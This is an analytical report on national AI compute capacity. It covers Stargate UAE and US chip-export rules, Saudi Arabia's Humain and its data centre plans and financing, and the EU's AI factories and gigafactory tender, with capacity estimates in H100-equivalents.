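Khazna is building the site for G42, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it under the plan the partners announced in May 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) names OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. The ownership is less certain than the use because Epoch AI infers from reported export agreements that "G42 and/or Oracle" can buy chips for the project. If Oracle buys some of the chips, the Emirati side will own the building and its power supply but only part of the compute.

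The arrangement resembles OpenAI's contracts with American cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion. It based that estimate on its standard cost per gigawatt, so the figure neither confirms nor contradicts the $30 billion in press reports. OpenAI avoids most of the initial capital cost, while G42 and its lenders take on the risk that OpenAI will later need less capacity than it ordered.

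### The first 200 megawatts

In December 2025, Al Mubarak said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). By then, more than 5,000 workers were on the site. In October 2026, after that deadline had passed, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the phase as almost finished. Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction on November 18.

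OpenAI already uses GPUs in UAE data centres for a pilot project that helps Abu Dhabi officials check food imports, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (November 2, 2026). The article does not name the data centres, and a service this small could run in any cloud company's building. The pilot is weak evidence that Stargate UAE has opened, so the whole cluster should be counted as capacity under construction.

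The number of chips in the first phase depends on what the 200 megawatts cover. If they cover only IT power, they would support about 91,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at 2.2 kilowatts each, or 230,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). If they also cover cooling, they would support 64,000 to 76,000 chips, or 160,000 to 190,000 H100e. They would support 100,000 chips only if they covered the racks alone.

Epoch AI projects about 2.02 million H100e for the full gigawatt of IT power in the first quarter of 2028. Five phases filled with GB300 chips would hold only about 1.15 million, so Epoch AI must expect newer chips in the later halls, with roughly twice the GB300's computing speed per megawatt. Its date is also earlier than other schedules. G42 estimated in October 2025 that the build-out would take three years, which points to late 2028, and a year later Khaleej Times reported that it would still take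 three more years.

| Capacity | Stage in November 2026 | H100e | Likely chip owner | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Under construction, nearly finished | 160,000–230,000 | G42 | OpenAI |
| Stargate UAE, remaining 800 MW | Under construction, due from 2028 | about 1.8 million, with newer chips | G42, perhaps Oracle | OpenAI |
| Rest of the campus, 4 GW | Announced | Depends on chip generation | Not settled | American cloud companies, under the 2025 plan |

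### Permission to buy the chips

American companies design nearly all the chips that Gulf data centre operators want, so the operators depend on American export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, decides which foreign buyers need a licence. Before July 2026, each large shipment to the UAE needed the bureau's approval, which could take months. American officials feared that Chinese companies could obtain the chips or rent them remotely.

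The two governments agreed on a framework in May 2025. According to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*, American media widely reported that it allowed the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a possible extension to 2030. If these were GB300 chips, they would amount to nearly 1.3 million H100e a year and need more than a gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI attributes 100,000 chips a year to G42 and/or Oracle, or about 250,000 H100e on the same basis. If these chips fall under the same agreement, up to four-fifths of the total would go to other buyers. The Commerce Department's description of the campus supports this split, because it reserved the compute for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers".

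Permits came more slowly. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not specify whether a GB300 means one GPU or a package of two. If it means one GPU, each company's allowance is about 89,000 H100e and would need roughly 77 megawatts of IT power. If it means a package, the allowance is about 177,000 H100e and would need roughly 154 megawatts. Neither would fill the 200-megawatt phase, if that figure is IT power. Yet G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring that phase online.

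The United States removed most of these limits on July 10, 2026. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or an agency's contractors and grantees
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027, unless the bureau extends the approval
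- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption applies only when the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list, so a university that buys chips with a government grant would need its own approval. The bureau also plans to favour licence applications that involve MGX. The rule sets no annual limit on chips, but the department calls the rule consistent with the May 2025 framework, so the two governments may still keep to an agreed limit.

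The UAE is the only Middle Eastern state with this status, as Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* pointed out. It received the status partly in return for military support. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran alongside the United States. Future American governments could reverse the decision, since it rests on an alliance and the goodwill of one administration.

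G42's own access is the least secure. If it does not become an American company by April 2027, it must apply to keep its approval. *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (The Next Web, September 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 did not comment. It had removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and it later agreed to build a monitoring system that lets American officials check who uses its clusters.

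A sale would make chip purchases more secure but weaken the UAE's claim to own the compute. It would also put a company that the UAE treats as its national AI champion under American majority ownership. Mubadala and Sheikh Tahnoon could keep influence through minority stakes, but they would need the new owners' agreement to move chips from a paying customer to a national project.

The policy also faces opposition in Washington. Shortly before President Trump returned to office, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had founded. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the new rule because it rewards G42 and MGX despite this connection and the risk of chips reaching China. The White House denies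 any conflict of interest, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that he had not discussed the chips with the Trump family or the company's executives. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in the Hindustan Times article that being a good partner in the war does not prove that the UAE can keep a data centre secure.

### What the Iran war changed

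The war that helped the UAE get its chips also endangered its data centres. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of its supposed location. The real site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

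Four people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the 5-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, September 2026). Officials were considering underground halls, air defences, blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Construction of the first phase would continue with some added protection.

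G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the project for security and resilience. An executive at a state AI company likewise told El Colombiano that work at Stargate UAE had never stopped. G42's reply doesn't rule out dispersal, because the company could build the first cluster on schedule while redesigning the other 4 gigawatts. But the evidence for the new layout comes from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

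### Why dispersal hampers very large training runs

Spreading computing capacity across several sites protects it, because one attack can destroy only part of it. This does little harm to inference, since separate sites can answer separate requests, and small experiments fit in one building. A very large training run is much harder to divide, because its chips must keep exchanging results.

Engineers usually divide the chips into groups that each hold one copy of the model and process different data. The chips in a group communicate many times during a single training step. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre, so a group split between two distant cities would spend much of its time waiting.

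The groups also have to combine their proposed changes to the parameters, usually once per step. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes per change, each site must send about two terabytes. This would take 16 seconds over a one-terabit-per-second connection, perhaps longer than the chips need to calculate the step. A connection of 100 terabits per second would take 0.16 seconds, but it would need 125 links of 800 gigabits per second each. Within one hall, each GB300 chip can have its own 800-gigabit-per-second link.

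Large developers can train a model across dispersed sites if they pay for enough fibre. Google reported that it trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres, running each copy of the model on machines close together. Researchers are also testing methods in which sites train separately for many steps before combining results, though this can reduce the quality of the model or require more computation. Dispersal makes very large runs more expensive, and also more fragile because a cut cable or one damaged site can stop the whole run.

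For the UAE, the effect depends on where the campus is split. Stargate UAE should remain in one place if the first phase proceeds as planned. The rest of the campus could occupy ten sites of 400 megawatts, each with about 450,000 H100e if G42 filled it with GB300 chips. Each site would have enough compute to train a large model on its own, but the campus would no longer offer one customer 5 gigawatts in a single location.

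### A national asset or a lab's cluster

Supporters of Stargate UAE regard it as a national asset. G42 probably owns the chips, the government can shape the company's plans, and Emirati institutions gain nearby access to advanced models. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, claimed that the full cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. Some of that use has begun. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, Mubadala and ADNOC, the emirate's oil company. ADNOC plans to run OpenAI's models on chips in the UAE.

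These benefits are real, but they all come from using finished models. A ministry that runs OpenAI's software on local chips can keep its data in the country and may get faster answers, but it does not gain the knowledge or compute to train such a model. It also depends on OpenAI for the model and its updates. The Abu Dhabi government could have bought similar access without building a gigawatt of data centre capacity for OpenAI, although it might have had less influence over price and location.

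The less flattering interpretation is that the UAE hosts and partly finances a lab's cluster. Its 2025 agreement with OpenAI also includes Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites. By November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If that deal goes through, the UAE could be investing in both OpenAI and its American data centres while hosting its cluster in Abu Dhabi.

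The second interpretation fits the evidence on research compute better. OpenAI is the expected user and one of the two operators, so it will probably decide whether the chips run experiments or answer customers' questions. If OpenAI stopped paying, G42 could look for Emirati users allowed under the export rules. While OpenAI keeps paying, the UAE's main gains are rent and bargaining power.

### What the state itself can direct

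Only a small part of the Emirati total can be linked to compute that the state could assign to its own projects. According to Kamel, Al Mubarak told a conference in December 2025 that the UAE had a "couple of thousand" chips, but he did not name the models. Two thousand chips would equal 2,000 H100e if they were H100s and about 5,000 if they were GB300s. The remark can't have been a precise count, since foreign cloud companies were running their own equipment in the country.

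G42 has other capacity abroad. Core42 leased 20 megawatts in a converted office building in Minneapolis in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). If Core42 fills the site with GB300 chips, it would hold 16,000 to 23,000 H100e. The lease is part of an effort to win American customers, so Emirati researchers would have to compete with paying clients for the capacity.

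These two pieces add up to between 18,000 and 28,000 H100e, though much of that may not be running yet. If G42 also received all 35,000 chips from the November 2025 approval and kept them for its own use, the total could approach 120,000 H100e, or about 200,000 if the American government counted each package of two GPUs as one chip. This is unlikely because Xiao plans to put the first deliveries into Stargate UAE. G42 has been free to buy more chips since July 2026, and any large purchase for its own clusters would change the estimate.

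Even the lower figure is large compared with the compute behind the country's best-known models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on up to 4,096 A100s, equivalent to about 1,300 H100s. The institute rented them from Amazon and reported using about seven million GPU-hours, or 2.2 million H100-hours. A cluster of 20,000 H100e could repeat that training run in less than five days at the same efficiency. G42's Arabic-language model, Jais, was trained on a machine in California that G42 had commissioned from the American chip company Cerebras. That machine's advertised speed assumes sparsity, so it can't be reliably converted to H100e.

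A cluster that a UAE ministry bought for its own work would be easier for the state to control than anything G42 owns. Under the July rule, government agencies can import the chips without a licence, and their approval has no expiry date.

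## Saudi Arabia: Humain

Saudi Arabia has put most of its AI plans in one company, Humain. Two state-controlled bodies own it, so its link to the government is simpler than G42's. Humain is at a much earlier stage than its announcements suggest. The chips it has described as running or arriving by late 2026 need about 50 megawatts, while its targets are in the thousands of megawatts.

### Ownership and business

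The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025. On November 1, 2026, the state-controlled oil company Saudi Aramco completed its purchase of a 49% stake, and PIF kept 51%. According to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash in 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. The number of chips among those assets isn't public, so the estimates below leave them out. PIF had already moved another of its companies, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, into Humain.

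Humain sells compute in two main ways. It can lease space and power to tenants who bring their own chips, or rent out time on chips it owns. It also develops models, including the Arabic language model ALLaM, and sells AI software to companies and government bodies.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, ran Aramco's digital arm before joining the company. He wants Saudi Arabia to be the "Switzerland of A.I.", where foreign developers run their models on cheap Saudi electricity, according to Observer's *Meet the Data Center Builders Behind A.I.’s Next IPO Wave* (2026). Humain was therefore set up largely as an exporter of computing power. Aramco expects to profit from its stake and to use Humain's chips in its industrial operations.

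### What runs today

In August 2025, Amin said that Humain had broken ground in Riyadh and Dammam. Each site was due to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). The systems Humain has since put into service are much smaller.

Humain's largest system probably uses AMD's MI355X chips. AMD (2026) announced on August 31 that this system was live and serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, but gave neither a chip count nor a location. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during 2026, according to Middle East AI News. That many MI355Xs would equal 33,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) and need about 30 megawatts of IT power. Some may not have been running in August, so 33,000 H100e is an upper limit for that month.

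AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called the system her company's largest inference cluster outside the United States. The MI355X suits inference because it has 288 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as the H100.

At about the same time, Humain launched a second service, a cloud based on Nvidia's B300 chips. The Ministry of Commerce uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration, according to Middle East AI News. Humain has not published the cluster's size, but its plans suggest a rough upper limit. It aims to reach about 35 megawatts by mid-2027, and in October it announced 14 megawatts of additional B300s for the same cloud. If the 35 megawatts include those 14, the cluster had at most 21 megawatts in September, enough for about 9,000 chips, or 20,000 to 23,000 H100e.

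Humain says customers already use more than 90% of this cluster. Middle East AI News takes this as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. This figure is weak evidence of that because the cluster's size is unknown, and one ministry and a few companies could fill a small cluster.

The third system is tiny. *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center* (Ismail, 2026) reported that Humain was installing 1,024 Qualcomm AI100 accelerators in February 2026, with the software company Adobe as the first customer. By September, Adobe was moving the captioning of its regional AI data onto Humain's Qualcomm chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. EnterpriseAM reported a target of 200 megawatts for the Qualcomm site in 2026. Even if each accelerator needed as much power as an H100 with its share of a server, this first phase would take only about 1.5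 megawatts.

Together, the three systems Humain has described have at most 57,000 H100e and need about 50 megawatts. Even if all the chips are in Riyadh and Dammam, they would use only about a quarter of the 200 megawatts promised for those cities, though the buildings may be ready for more.

Saudi Arabia had 467 megawatts of data centre capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021, according to official statistics reported by Hancock (2026) in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*. The 2026 figure covers every data centre in the country, including ordinary cloud and corporate facilities. Converting it at the rate for GB300 chips would give about 530,000 H100e, more than nine times the upper limit for Humain.

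### The project list

Humain's planned projects are much larger, but their stages and legal status differ. The table shows where each stood in late 2026. Its H100e figures assume GB300 chips where Humain has not named the chip. Megawatt figures marked "about" are calculated from chip counts.

| Project | Stage | Chips | Megawatts | H100e | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD cluster | Operating, perhaps in part | 13,000 MI355X by end of 2026 | about 30 | up to 33,000 | Saudi and foreign companies |
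| Nvidia cloud | Operating | B300, number not public | up to 21 | up to 23,000 | Ministry of Commerce, companies |
| Qualcomm racks | Operating | 1,024 AI100 | under 2 | under 1,000 | Adobe |
| Nvidia plan, first part | Announced, installation due from late 2026 | 6,000 B300 | 14 | 14,000–15,000 | Humain's cloud |
| Nvidia plan, second part | Announced, subject to final agreements | 21,000 Vera Rubin | 70 | 170,000–270,000 | Unnamed US client for 50 MW |
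| AMD joint venture, next phase | Announced, due from second half of 2027 | MI400 series | up to 250 | 285,000 or more | Not named |
| Oxagon, first block | Under construction | Nvidia chips supplied by tenant | 100 | 82,000–114,000 | Nebius for up to 50 MW, preliminary agreement |
| Riyadh, Al-Saad | Announced, at tender | Not named | 100, option for 200 | 82,000–114,000 at first | Not named |
| xAI site | Announced, framework agreement | 18,000 GB300 at first | 50 at first, over 500 in all | 46,000 at first | SpaceXAI (xAI) |
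| Amazon "AI Zone", Riyadh | Announced | 150,000 Nvidia chips | about 330 if GB300 | up to 380,000 | Amazon's cloud customers |
| Qualcomm expansion | Announced, non-binding memorandum in 2025 | AI200 and AI250 possible | 200 | Not calculable | Not named |

The rows can't simply be added up, because some buildings will probably hold chips listed in another row and companies often announce the same chips more than once. According to Middle East AI News, Humain and Nvidia expanded their plans in November 2025 to as many as 600,000 GPUs over three years, split between Saudi Arabia and the United States. The Amazon and xAI deals date from the same month, so that total probably includes their chips.

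The xAI project is the clearest case of Saudi capacity meant for a frontier lab's own research. Elon Musk announced it at a forum in Washington, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* described a framework agreement under which the first 18,000 GB300s would help train future versions of Grok, xAI's model. Musk said the first phase would be 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). That is consistent with the chip count, since 18,000 GB300s would need 49 to 56 megawatts including cooling.

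It is less clear whether those chips are additional. According to SemiAnalysis, Humain's first order from Nvidia, in May 2025, was also for 18,000 GB300s. The 50-megawatt figure appeared again in October 2026, when Humain and Nvidia reserved that much Vera Rubin capacity for an American client. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) did not name the client. It could be SpaceXAI, taking newer chips for the same phase, but it could equally be another company.

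Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's zone would hold 150,000 Nvidia chips, some of them GB300s, and Observer puts the investment at more than $5 billion. At $43,000 each, 150,000 GB300s would cost about $6.5 billion, excluding the building. Either the project would have to cost well over $5 billion, or many of the chips would have to be cheaper models. Amazon's ordinary cloud region in Saudi Arabia is separate and was on track to open by the end of 2026, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026).

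Humain's original agreement with AMD covered 500 megawatts over five years for up to $10 billion. AMD, Cisco and Humain now plan up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 through a venture they will jointly own, though how it will divide the chips is not public. AMD has warned investors that export rules and licensing, among other risks, could disrupt the plan. Saudi Arabia does not have the licence-free status that the UAE gained in July 2026.

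### Oxagon and the Riyadh contracts

Humain and the data centre developer DataVolt started building a campus around the end of August 2026 in Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast that is part of the kingdom's Neom development project. The first 100-megawatt block is part of a 360-megawatt phase, and the whole campus is planned for 1.5 gigawatts. Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, signed a preliminary agreement in October to take up to half of the first block.

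DataVolt will own and operate the site, according to EnterpriseAM. Nebius, a Dutch company, is expected to install Nvidia equipment there for its own customers around the world, according to Arab News. If the agreement becomes final, Humain will have helped to develop the campus and find the tenant, but Nebius, rather than the Saudi state, will own the compute in Nebius's half.

The Oxagon timetable has slipped. In February 2025, Neom and DataVolt planned to invest about $5 billion and have 1.5 gigawatts operating there by 2028. By September 2026, the target for 2028 was 100 megawatts, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Arab News later reported that Nebius's share would open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. Both dates could be right if the first hall opens in late 2027 and the rest follows, so it is safer to count the full capacity from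 2028.

Humain's building contracts are firmer evidence than its chip announcements, because contractors expect payment. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reports that Al Moammar Information Systems has begun executing an 8.8 billion riyal ($2.3 billion) contract for 250 megawatts. A group of contractors won an estimated $200 million contract for the first phase of a Riyadh site for Humain and Center3, a subsidiary of the telecoms company STC. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that a 100-megawatt facility at Al-Saad, estimated to cost $1 billion, was still at tender in mid-October.

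The 250-megawatt contract works out at $9.4 billion per gigawatt and the Al-Saad tender at $10 billion. Both are near the $12 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's cost model for a site without servers and networks. The Riyadh contracts therefore cover halls and power systems but not the chips, which still have to be bought.

### Which target to believe

Reports differ on Humain's target for 2030. Hancock reported 1.9 gigawatts in September 2026, as did Middle East AI News. Reports since October have given 3 gigawatts, including the announcement of the Aramco deal (covered in Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). The higher figure is better supported as a statement of current intentions because it is newer and appears alongside the owners' own announcement. For 2034, the reports agree on more than 6 gigawatts, and one gives 6.6.

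EnterpriseAM reported that Humain's nearer target was 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, more than it had previously planned. That would be 3.6 times the capacity of all the kingdom's data centres combined in early 2026. The systems already operating, the October Nvidia plan, the next phase of the AMD joint venture, the first Oxagon block, the 250-megawatt contract, Al-Saad and xAI's first phase add up to about 900 megawatts. That total is generous because it may count some capacity twice, once as halls and again as the chips that go into them, and it assumes that every project finishes on time. Another 330 megawatts for Amazon would still leave Humain about 500 megawatts short.

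Humain may be counting capacity that it has contracted or started to build. That would make 1.7 gigawatts more plausible, but little of it would be operating compute. Humain says the war with Iran has not delayed its plans.

Humain aims to supply 6% of the world's AI compute by 2034. World capacity was probably around 50 million H100e in late 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million a year earlier and the growth rate it reported. Humain's 57,000 H100e would be about 0.1% of that. To reach 6% in eight years, its share would have to grow by about two-thirds every year.

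### Contracts first, then borrowing

At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 3 gigawatts would cost $114 billion. Humain does not expect its shareholders to provide that money. According to EnterpriseAM, it plans to sign customers first, then use their contracts to attract loans and outside investors. The method comes from commercial property, where a developer puts in some of its own money, borrows the rest against a lease, and repays the loan from 10 or 15 years of rent. Humain's lenders would therefore care as much about its customers' finances as about the buildings.

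Humain is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for a domestic data centre fund, which still needs regulatory approval. A separate fund would pay for GPUs and other equipment, which lose value much faster than buildings. Humain also plans to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, although Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) noted that the company had set no definite timetable or size for the offering. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF wants its companies to draw less on state money. He also pointed out that if Humain listed in 2029, the public would be investing before most of its construction spending.

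The state continues to lend to Humain. In January 2026, the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) agreed to non-binding terms for lending up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts, according to ITWeb's *HUMAIN and Infra Announce AI and Digital Financing Framework Agreement* (2026). Arab News reported that the first actual loans, of up to $667 million, followed in November. About $293 million is for GPUs drawing 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for substations and grid connections that could later serve up to 1 gigawatt. At Epoch AI's price, chips for 25 megawatts would cost roughly $460 million, so the GPU loan would cover about three-fifths of that.

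Aramco's cash, the hoped-for fund and the Infra loans add up to $5.8 billion, or about 5% of the $114 billion cost of 3 gigawatts. PIF's own contribution would raise that share. Tenants who bring their own chips would also raise it, because they would take on about two-thirds of the cost. If every tenant did so, Humain and its partners would need $36 billion. Humain therefore has a strong reason to lease out halls instead of owning compute, but the more it leases out, the less compute the Saudi state will control.

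Long contracts also favour foreign customers. Cloud companies and AI labs can commit to tens of megawatts for years, while universities and ministries usually need far less and depend on annual budgets. Aramco is the main exception, since it has the money and the workload to be an anchor tenant.

Humain is also trying to create demand through its own investments. It plans a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more that will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the country. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates called this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". A contract with a company Humain has funded could still be profitable, but lenders would have reason to treat it as weaker evidence of demand than Nebius's agreement.

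### What is left for Saudi users

Foreign AI companies would get about 600 megawatts of the capacity with a known destination: 500 for SpaceXAI and 50 each for Nebius and the unnamed American client. The systems Humain already has in operation and the unreserved part of the October Nvidia plan come to about 85 megawatts. These figures exclude Amazon's zone, which Saudi customers could also rent, and the AMD joint venture, which has not named its tenants. Foreign companies would therefore have nearly nine-tenths of the total, although the largest part of their share depends on xAI's framework agreement.

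The Saudi part is more substantial when measured in H100e. The 6,000 new B300s would add about 15,000 to the current maximum of 57,000. The Vera Rubin chips that the American client has not reserved would add another 48,000 to 78,000, if Nvidia delivers them and they are 8 to 13 times as fast as an H100. Humain could then have 120,000 to 150,000 H100e for its own cloud by the end of 2027. Foreign customers already use some of Humain's capacity. If they took half, Saudi users and Humain's own researchers would share 60,000 to 75,000 H100e. The AMD joint venture could multiply that amount if it reserved much of its next phase for the kingdom.

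Most Saudi demand so far is for running finished models. Besides the Ministry of Commerce, Aramco is likely to be the biggest user. The company attributes $5.3 billion in value to its own technology in 2025, nearly half of it from AI, according to Arab News' *Aramco’s AI drives half of its $5.3bn in technology value, official says*. Its AI applications include a system that screens more than a billion potential cyber threats a year.

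Humain's own models need much less compute than its tenants do. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» تطلق منصة ذكاء اصطناعي صوتي تفهم اللهجات العربية وتحاكي المحادثات الطبيعية* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Humain released an open speech-recognition model for Arabic and English with 80 million parameters, small enough to run on ordinary processors. Humain published no accuracy figures with it. Humain could also train larger Arabic models. With a tenth of its current maximum compute, it could repeat the final training run of Falcon 180B, the Emirati model of 2023, in about 17 days at the same efficiency.

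Humain has not said how much of its capacity it reserves for its own research. Customers use more than 90% of its Nvidia cloud, so a large training run would need chips from the AMD cluster or would displace paying customers. PIF and Aramco could order Humain to set chips aside, but once those chips backed loans, lenders relying on the rental income would probably object.

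## The European Union: AI factories and AI gigafactories

In Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, companies close to the state build data centres and look for tenants. The European Union (EU) instead supports AI factories and much larger AI gigafactories. For the AI factories, public bodies buy supercomputers and share the computing time among researchers and companies. Some AI factories are running and others are under construction. Private groups would build and own the gigafactories, and public bodies would be among their customers. The gigafactories are still at the tender stage, so their capacity counts as announced.

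### AI factories

An AI factory combines a public supercomputer with a support service that helps companies and researchers use it. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a body of the EU and participating countries, runs the programme. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), there are 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas". Start-ups and small firms get the support for free.

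JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is the largest of these supercomputers with a known chip count. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the gigafactories put its capacity at about 24,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The table compares it with three older EuroHPC machines, using their operators' published chip counts.

| Machine | Location | AI chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
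| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | about 24,000 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | about 4,500 |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | about 4,400 |
| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | 11,912 AMD MI250X | 2,300–4,600 |

LUMI's figure is a range because its chips are no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so it looks weaker in an 8-bit comparison. The four machines total 35,000 to 38,000 H100e, excluding Alice Recoque in France, which EuroHPC JU described as deployed in July 2026 but did not use as its reference for the most powerful AI factory.

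JUPITER alone could repeat the final training run of Falcon 180B, an Emirati model released in 2023, in about four days at the same efficiency. An AI developer would rarely get the whole machine, because JUPITER also serves climate science, physics and other fields. EuroHPC JU allocates computing time through calls for applications.

Several factories were still buying their main machines in 2026. ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* describes a successor to LUMI with AMD's MI430X chips and ten times LUMI's AI capacity. That would be 23,000 to 46,000 H100e, depending on how LUMI is rated. At the price of Nvidia's B300, the €387 million contract would buy at most 26,000 H100e, so the lower end of that range is more likely unless AMD's chips are much cheaper.

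EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of Discoverer++* (2026) set a June deadline for bids to supply a machine in Sofia by the end of the year. Tenders for MeluXina-AI in Luxembourg, AI:AT in Vienna and NLAIF in the Netherlands closed in March and April. EuroHPC JU will own all four machines, which gives the public much firmer control over them than the UAE or Saudi Arabia has over the compute it leases to foreign companies, though the European machines are far smaller.

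The best available guide to the programme's total size is its budget. EuroHPC JU told prospective gigafactory bidders that the AI factories were a €2.6 billion investment in 16 countries. Spending all of that on servers and networks at Epoch AI's prices would buy about 130,000 H100e. Some of the money pays for staff and support, which lowers the figure, but the budget may exclude existing machines such as JUPITER, which would raise it. The finished network could therefore plausibly have 100,000 to 170,000 H100e, compared with fewer than 40,000 in the four machines above. Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed in November 2026 that only some of the factories were running.

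### The gigafactory call

The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025. It first planned up to five but raised the number to seven after strong interest from countries and industry, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC JU opened the call for tenders on July 30, 2026. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion from private investors.

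Lot 1 of the call is for up to four medium-sized sites, each eligible for up to €500 million from the EU, and Lot 2 is for up to three large sites, each eligible for up to €1 billion. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, lists 18 countries that have agreed to buy compute jointly, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria are among the nine that have not.

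Sites would grow in two phases. Only the first has firm funding, with €1 billion from the EU for all seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have not yet agreed on.

### The size rule in chips

A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful European AI factory. EuroHPC JU uses JUPITER, which has 24,000 H100e, as the reference machine. Three and four times that number are 72,000 and 96,000, which the tender rounds up to 75,000 for a medium-sized site and 100,000 for a large one. Agence Europe gives 25,000 processors for the most powerful factory, and three and four times that number match the tender's figures exactly.

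| | Each medium site (Lot 1) | Each large site (Lot 2) | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum in phase 1 (H100e) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| The same in GB300 chips | 9,900 | 15,800 | 87,000 |
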